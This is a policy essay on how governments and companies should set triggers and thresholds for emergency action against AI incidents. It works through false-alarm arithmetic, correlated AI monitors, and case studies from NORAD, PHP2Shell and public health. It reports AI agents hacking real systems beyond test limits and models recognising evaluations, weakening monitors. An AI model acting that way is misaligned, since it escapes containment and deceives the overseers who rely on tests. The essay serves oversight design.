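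Circuit breakers can work at several scales. A company might limit how fast agents can act or require a person's approval at set points. A government could prepare to separate parts of a network, and several governments could agree on how to disconnect systems across borders. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

The Kill Switch Act would suit a hostile incident better than a fast accident, because an accident lasting minutes would be over before the Secretary had consulted two other officials. The bill would ensure that a company had a switch, but stopping a fast accident would also require a rule for using it without an order.

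Gruetzemacher also proposes a rule for choosing how far to escalate. The damage from the incident should be roughly as large as the damage the emergency measure would cause. If shutting down a cloud region would cost $500 million, an incident that threatened $50 million in losses would not justify it, but one that threatened $5 billion would. Officials have to base the comparison on the harm they expect if they do nothing, because waiting for losses to reach $500 million would forfeit much of the benefit of acting.

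The framework gives little guidance on how to tell a hostile system from an accident, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. In the first hours, officials could isolate the system, which is appropriate in either case. The framework also doesn't cover how governments would coordinate, although no single government could reach all of a system spread across several countries.

### Objections to emergency powers

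Governments can abuse emergency powers or keep them after the danger has passed. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades. In China, where controlling information is a central aim of AI regulation, officials might use an AI emergency to suppress unwelcome content.

The Kill Switch Act has some safeguards against abuse, including court review and a report to Congress after each order. But its definition of loss of control is loose enough that an official could use a minor fault as grounds to punish a company. It also sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one. An automatic expiry, perhaps after 14 days unless a court extended the order, would make abuse harder without slowing the first response.

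Another objection is that no order can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The bill would not cover most people running their own copies, and a small hosting company could fall below the bill's revenue threshold. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes Lieu arguing that closed models are already hacking other companies. He is right that a shutdown power would help with those models. For open-weight models, governments would need help from cloud providers and network operators.

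Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience has a clear advantage over a kill switch because backup systems and faster software repairs also help against human attackers and ordinary failures, so they would be useful even if no AI emergency ever came.

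Gruetzemacher also favours resilience, but partly because it would make emergency powers easier to use. Leaders may hesitate to cut power or networks if they expect people to go without food and medicine. Reserves and backups would reduce the harm from a shutdown. Gruetzemacher also suggests that large power plants keep a physical off switch that people control and nobody can override through software.

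### The case for standing plans

Supporters of standing plans can accept most of these objections. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on highly advanced AI to develop mainly through crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain for lawmakers to address them all beforehand. In a crisis, officials will use whatever powers they have, and if they have no suitable law, they may turn to export controls, which are largely exempt from the usual court review of government decisions. A law written in advance could give them a narrower power and make them answer for how they used it.

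A plan also doesn't require everyone to agree that an emergency is close. Zhang and colleagues cite the researcher Holden Karnofsky's case for "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to adopt a particular safeguard if a model reaches a particular ability. People who doubt that a model will ever reach it can still accept the promise, because the developer has to do little until then. The same reasoning applies to a government's plan if the evidence needed to activate it is specific enough.

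A written plan may not work in practice. RAND has suggested giving players in future exercises draft plans to criticise, and letting some of them trace the attack quickly. Governments could test the Kill Switch Act in a similar exercise before they have to rely on it, by asking the officials it names to decide whether to issue an order when the evidence is incomplete and a company's lawyers are objecting.

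## What the cases share, and how to weigh false alarms against late detection

An official who has to decide on incomplete evidence needs to know how far to trust it. The table compares the warning signs from the cases so far, separating large break-ins from accumulations of small incidents. It includes high scores on tests of dangerous abilities because company thresholds depend on them.

| Warning sign | What someone observes | Who usually sees it first | Likely detection delay | What else could explain it |
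|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled self-replication | Working copies of a model on machines whose owners never agreed to host them | Cloud providers, or researchers who run decoy servers | Days to weeks | Ordinary malware, or cloud software starting authorised copies |
| Broken encryption | A forged signature or a recovered private key | Whoever found the method | None if the finder announces it, years if a spy agency uses it | A stolen key, or faulty software around a sound cipher |
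| A large break-in by agents | Hostile activity on an outside organisation's network | The victim | Up to 2½ days for Hugging Face, 11½ days for OpenAI, seven months for one of Anthropic's cases | A human attacker, or a test that the victim had agreed to |
| Many small incidents | The same kind of workaround in many records | The developer | About two months for the false tip in Philadelphia | Heavier use of the model, or a more thorough search |
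| A high score on a test of dangerous abilities | A model completing tasks that people thought were beyond it | The developer | Days, or indefinitely if the model hides its abilities | Easy targets, leaked answers or cheating |

People detected incidents fastest when they were defending their own systems. Hugging Face's staff were watching their own network, while OpenAI had to notice that some of its thousands of agents, all meant to be hacking, were hacking the wrong target. Outside scrutiny also helped. The UK AI Security Institute was the first to report that Claude Mythos 5 had exceeded the limits of a hacking test, because the institute was running the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company found its January break-in only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

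Many of the innocent explanations are quick to check. A machine's owner can say whether they installed a model on it, and a software maker can find out whether a thief could have reached its signing key. A high test score takes longer to assess because somebody has to repeat the test against harder targets. These checks will usually give officials a better estimate of the danger but not proof, so they need a rule for how probable the danger must be before they act.

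### How probable is probable enough

Responding to a danger that is not there wastes some amount, C. Responding to a real one averts some harm, B, counted after subtracting what the response itself costs. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, acting gains *p* × B on average and loses (1 − *p*) × C. Acting is therefore better than doing nothing when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

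p > C ÷ (C + B)

Suppose an incident would do 1,000 units of harm, and officials have two measures that would each prevent all of it. Cutting a model's access to the internet does 10 units of harm, which leaves B at 990. The threshold is 10 ÷ 1,000, so officials should act if they think the danger is more than 1 per cent likely. Shutting down a cloud region does 100 units of harm, which leaves B at 900 and raises the threshold to 10 per cent. The numbers here and in the calculations that follow are illustrative.

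In both examples, the threshold is the cost of the measure divided by the harm it would prevent. Gruetzemacher's advice to compare those two amounts therefore fits the rule, as long as officials multiply the harm by the chance that it will happen.

A measure that would probably fail has a small B, however great the danger, so even near-certainty of an emergency would not justify switching off datacentres to stop a replicator on household devices. If officials can decide again tomorrow, B should include only the harm that acting today would prevent and acting tomorrow would not. Waiting a day means about a quarter more copies of a replicator that doubles every three days, but it may do no harm if the model is already idle.

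The same rule gives a company and the public different answers. Suppose a developer would bear all 10 units of loss from a pause but only a tenth of the 1,000 units of harm. Its threshold is 10 ÷ 100, or 10 per cent, while the public's is 1 per cent. An honest developer that looked only at its own losses would keep going when the probability of harm was between 1 and 10 per cent, though everyone else would want it to stop.

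### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far an alarm should move an official. It needs three inputs. The prior is the probability of danger before any alarm. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is how often it goes off when nothing is wrong. Then

P(danger, given an alarm) = (prior × hit rate) ÷ (prior × hit rate + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

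Take a monitor that somebody checks once a month, with a prior of 0.1 per cent, a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent:

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.043

The result, 4.3 per cent, surprises many people who expect a detector with a 90 per cent hit rate to be right most of the time. Suppose the monitor runs for 100,000 months. The danger is real in 100 of them, and the monitor catches 90 of those. It also goes off in 2 per cent of the other 99,900 months, which makes 1,998 false alarms, or about 22 for every real one.

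A single alarm therefore justifies cutting the model's internet access, where the threshold is 1 per cent, but not shutting down a cloud region. On average, cutting access would gain about 33 units, while shutting down the region would lose about 57.

Now suppose a second monitor, which works in a separate way and has the same error rates, also goes off. It would go off for 81 of the 90 real alarms but only about 40 of the 1,998 false ones. The probability of danger rises to 67 per cent, which is more than enough to justify either measure.

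False alarms also accumulate. Over a year of monthly checks with no real danger, the chance of at least one from the first monitor is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.215

or about 21.5 per cent. The chance that both monitors give a false alarm in the same month at some point in the year is less than half a per cent. A developer that adopts the cheap measure has to expect to use it needlessly every few years, and should design it so that staff don't dread using it.

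Companies do revise their risk estimates in response to incidents, though usually in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", and cites the summer's disclosures as the reason. The revision is in the right direction, but with words alone it is hard to tell whether a change has crossed anybody's threshold.

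### When two alarms are really one

The rise from 4.3 to 67 per cent depends on the second monitor being independent of the first. Suppose instead that both monitors read the same faulty records, so the second repeats half of the first's false alarms. It would then go off in 999 of the 1,998 false cases, and the probability of danger would rise only to 7.5 per cent. Officials who thought the alarms were independent would shut down a cloud region on evidence that did not justify it.

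On 9 November 1979, screens at the Pentagon and at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on alert and fighters took off. Within minutes officers had checked the satellites and radars that would have detected the launches, and found nothing. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system, which passed it on to the other command posts. Because all the screens showed the same data, they counted as only one signal. The satellites and radars provided an independent second one.

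AI monitoring has a similar weakness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly use one AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning. Two monitors built on the same model may well make the same mistakes, so a company that wants independent confirmation should look to a different kind of evidence, such as network traffic or a complaint from a victim.

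Incidents can also share a cause. Anthropic's four break-ins all occurred in misconfigured tests built by one partner, so they are little more evidence of how often containment fails than a single failure would be. They are better evidence of what the models are inclined to do, because several Claude models attacked real systems when they had the opportunity.

### When people disagree about the inputs

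Nobody knows the true prior for an AI emergency, so two people who agree on every fact about an alarm could still respond differently. A sceptic who put the prior at 0.01 per cent a month, ten times lower than in the example, would raise that to about 0.4 per cent after one alarm and take neither measure. Someone who put it at 1 per cent would raise it to 31 per cent and take both.

More alarms would eventually bring their estimates together. They would still disagree about B, because it concerns what would happen if nobody acted. Suppose a shutdown would do 100 units of harm. A person who expects an AI takeover to do 100,000 units of harm would order the shutdown if the probability of a takeover were at least 0.1 per cent, while a person who expects 500 units would require 20 per cent. At 4.3 per cent, the first would order the shutdown and the second would refuse.

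A large enough B can justify almost anything on the faintest suspicion, so the rule is easy to abuse. One partial remedy is to take the worst outcomes of the measure as seriously as those of the danger. For example, cutting power to a region could kill people, and using crisis powers needlessly could discredit them. Another partial remedy is to agree on B for each measure in advance, when no particular company or official stands to gain from the answer.

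### Tests that models recognise

The 90 per cent hit rate depends on a dangerous model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere, which it may not do if it recognises the test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96 per cent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

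*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 per cent of its automated audits, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the effect made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much, so nobody can correct the hit rate for it.

Test recognition weakens reassuring results far more than alarming ones. Suppose it halved the hit rate to 45 per cent. An alarm would still raise the probability of danger to 2.2 per cent, enough for the cheap measure. A month without an alarm would lower the probability from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 1,800, compared with about 1 in 10,000 at the original hit rate.

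*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected in May. A monitor's hit rate measured in the spring could be badly out of date by the winter. Evidence from real use is more reliable, because a break-in at another company is still a break-in, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

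### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 thousands of organisations had to make this kind of decision overnight. Researchers had found several bugs in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, in 2024 but left them alone because nobody could exploit them. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, recounts how a team at the security firm Calif developed working attacks in 2026 with help from AI. The flaws became known as PHP2Shell. After months of private work with the largest web hosts, the PHP Foundation released the fixes to everyone on 21 October.

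The Korea Times' *Rush to patch software flaw that could impact 70% of websites worldwide* (2026) reports that the FBI advised operators to take their sites offline if they could not update them immediately. Governments in Europe and elsewhere closed some of their own sites as a precaution that day, according to AsiaOne's *Hacking attempts surge as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites.

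*PHP重大漏洞致日本多网站暂停服务* (钱, 2026), a Chinese report from Tokyo, describes the disruption in Japan when organisations suspended online services over a serious PHP vulnerability. One railway group suspended about 60 websites. Passengers of another could not look up train information, and an airline stopped accepting refund requests and flight changes. Several banks and brokers also suspended services, though the national banking association had found no effect on payments between banks. No government department had confirmed a break-in.

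*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaw to 17 October, four days before the fixes, so it had not stayed completely secret. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the next day. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that he had set up to be easy to attack, but nobody had reported a mass attack.

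Palo Alto Networks also had to withdraw an alarm. On 23 October its research group linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws, but two days later it said it could not confirm the link. Anyone who had treated the first report as proof would have been acting on a single unconfirmed signal.

### How a prevented disaster resembles a false alarm

Six weeks after the fixes came out, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". This is hard to answer because a successful response and a needless one look the same afterwards. In both cases the websites are still there, and the only visible effect of closing them for a night is the inconvenience.

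Luitjes (2026), a freelance developer, argued in *I want my Wednesday back* on 23 October that the attack took far too much work for criminals to use on a mass scale within minutes, and criticised security vendors who had implied otherwise. But Luitjes also thought the flaw was critical and wanted people to patch it as soon as possible. Whittaker credits the outcome partly to the private coordination, which protected the biggest hosts early, and partly to luck, because the bugs were hard to exploit.

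One way to tell whether a warning prevented a disaster or overstated the threat is to look at those who ignored it. Many websites remained unpatched in late October, and attackers had not broken into them in large numbers. If patching alone had prevented the disaster, those sites should have suffered. That they didn't suggests officials overestimated the attackers, as the vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency more or less acknowledged when he said the agency had been "expecting a much faster track". The decoys show that the danger was still real. AI incidents will rarely offer such a comparison group, because when a model is halted, there is usually no identical copy left running. Researchers can sometimes create one, as Anthropic did when it reran one of its model's break-ins to see how often the model would have continued.

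It is also unfair to judge the response by the outcome. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) describes how, in July, attackers started using a flaw in WordPress, the popular website software, about 90 minutes after its fix came out. Nobody could be sure in October that PHP would be different. A shop that would lose $1,000 in sales by closing for the night, and $100,000 from a break-in, should close if it thinks the chance of a break-in that night is above 1 per cent. It was reasonable to fear a chance that high on 21 October. A railway whose passengers rely on its website for train times needed a stronger reason to take the site offline.

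A false alarm can have side benefits, which reduce C. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria hoped the hype had at least won people the support they needed to patch critical systems. A false alarm can also make the next warning less credible, which increases C. Officials could limit that loss of credibility by publishing their probability estimate with the warning, since an estimate of a 20 per cent chance of a mass attack isn't proved wrong if no attack comes.

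### One early response and one late one

The history of public health includes two famous errors in opposite directions. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine flu virus that scientists thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The next month President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but the virus never spread beyond the base. Doctors linked the vaccine to roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials suspended the programme in December.

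Making the vaccine was defensible, because a pandemic could have killed a great many people and production takes months. The worse mistake was to treat making the vaccine and giving it to people as one decision. No outbreak appeared anywhere between March and October, even during the southern hemisphere's winter, so the probability of a pandemic was falling throughout that period. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, came to favour stockpiling the doses until the virus reappeared. Stockpiling would have kept most of B with only a small part of C.

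The World Health Organization (WHO) responded too slowly to Ebola in 2014. It learned of an outbreak in Guinea in March but did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity with staff in the region, had warned in June that the outbreak was out of control. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

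The evidence was plentiful by then, so this was not a detection delay in the usual sense. WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June but worried that it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. Critics had also accused WHO of overreacting to the 2009 flu pandemic, which may have made it more cautious. The delay resembles OpenAI's in June 2026, when staff saw what their agents were doing and let the test continue.

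The WHO's only formal options were to declare an international emergency or not. An independent panel later recommended an intermediate level of alert. With one, officials might have raised the alarm in the spring, when a modest response could still have done a lot of good. Both episodes therefore support dividing a large decision into smaller ones, each with its own threshold.

### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

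In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argued that people should not expect any event to settle whether to act on the danger. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* draws on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a waiting room. Seventy-five per cent of people waiting alone reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

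Yudkowsky concluded that people often recognise smoke but are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm works mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, which makes it socially acceptable to leave. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but none that would work like a fire alarm. He was writing about the arrival of human-level AI, but the argument applies just as well to dangerous incidents.

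Reactions to the attack on Hugging Face mostly support his view. The attack gave about as much warning as anyone could have asked for, yet experts disagreed about how serious it was, and no government order to halt a model appears in the published accounts.

The stronger claim that nobody will act without a fire alarm has held up less well. OpenAI withdrew its research model, more than 1,000 people signed the letter on pacing AI development, and the UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident in August. None of them waited for general agreement or needed it, because an emergency measure requires agreement only among those with the power to take it. But each of them acted within their own organisation or called on somebody else to act. Shutting down a cloud region or a rival's model would take far wider agreement.

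The PHP emergency came much closer to a real fire alarm. The FBI and other agencies gave urgent public advice within hours, and an organisation that closed its website could point to many others doing the same. The agencies had large advantages that they would lack in an ambiguous incident inside an AI company. The researchers had shown that the flaw was real, a fix was ready, and officials in several countries had been planning for the release.

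A fire alarm also works because people agreed on what it means and installed it before the fire. Yudkowsky is probably right that no AI incident will serve as an alarm on its own. But governments and companies may be able to agree beforehand to treat certain events as alarms, which is the purpose of a trigger.

### Fixed triggers and judgement

A fixed trigger is most useful when the people in charge have a reason to delay. On 27 June, nobody at OpenAI had to justify letting the test continue, but anyone who stopped it would have had to explain the interruption. If a rule had halted the test automatically, anyone who wanted to continue would have had to justify that instead. The rule would also have worked at a weekend, and it would have applied however important the test was to the company.

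But a fixed trigger covers only what the people who wrote it foresaw. A company that knows the threshold can stay just below it, and so could a model that recognised the test. The trigger's wording can also be too broad in one place and too narrow in another, as in the AI Kill Switch Act. The greatest danger is that a false alarm sets off an automatic response. In the 1979 alert, a training exercise could have started a nuclear war if the United States had tied retaliation to what the warning screens showed. Officers prevented this by using their judgement and checking another source.

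The right balance between false alarms and late detection depends on how much harm a mistake would do. On the illustrative numbers, a rule that cut a model's internet access at the first alarm would do so needlessly about once every four years, and staff could restore the connection as soon as they had found the fault. Automatic circuit breakers are therefore sensible for measures of this kind. Officials should make the decision themselves before a cloud region is shut down, because the alarms might share a cause and the damage would be hard to undo.

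Judgement also works better with a deadline. A trigger can require an official to make a decision without dictating what it should be. When a second alarm goes off, for instance, a named official might have six hours to order the shutdown or record the reasons for refusing. A one-day deadline would have been too late for the attack on Hugging Face. The WHO had no deadline in 2014 and could keep putting off the decision.

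Fixed conditions can also help at the end of an emergency measure. After its August incident, the UK institute promised to tighten controls on internet access, introduce live monitoring and review how it designs its tests before resuming the riskiest ones. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of the work. The institute chose the conditions itself, but it published them first, so outsiders could check the restart against them.

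Any trigger that relies on tests also needs an expiry date. If models are getting better at recognising evaluations, a threshold that was sound in May may, by December, miss most of what it was meant to catch. Whoever sets the trigger could require its hit rate to be measured again every three months, for instance by planting a known fault in a model and checking whether the monitors find it. If the monitors miss the fault, months without an alarm are not evidence of safety.
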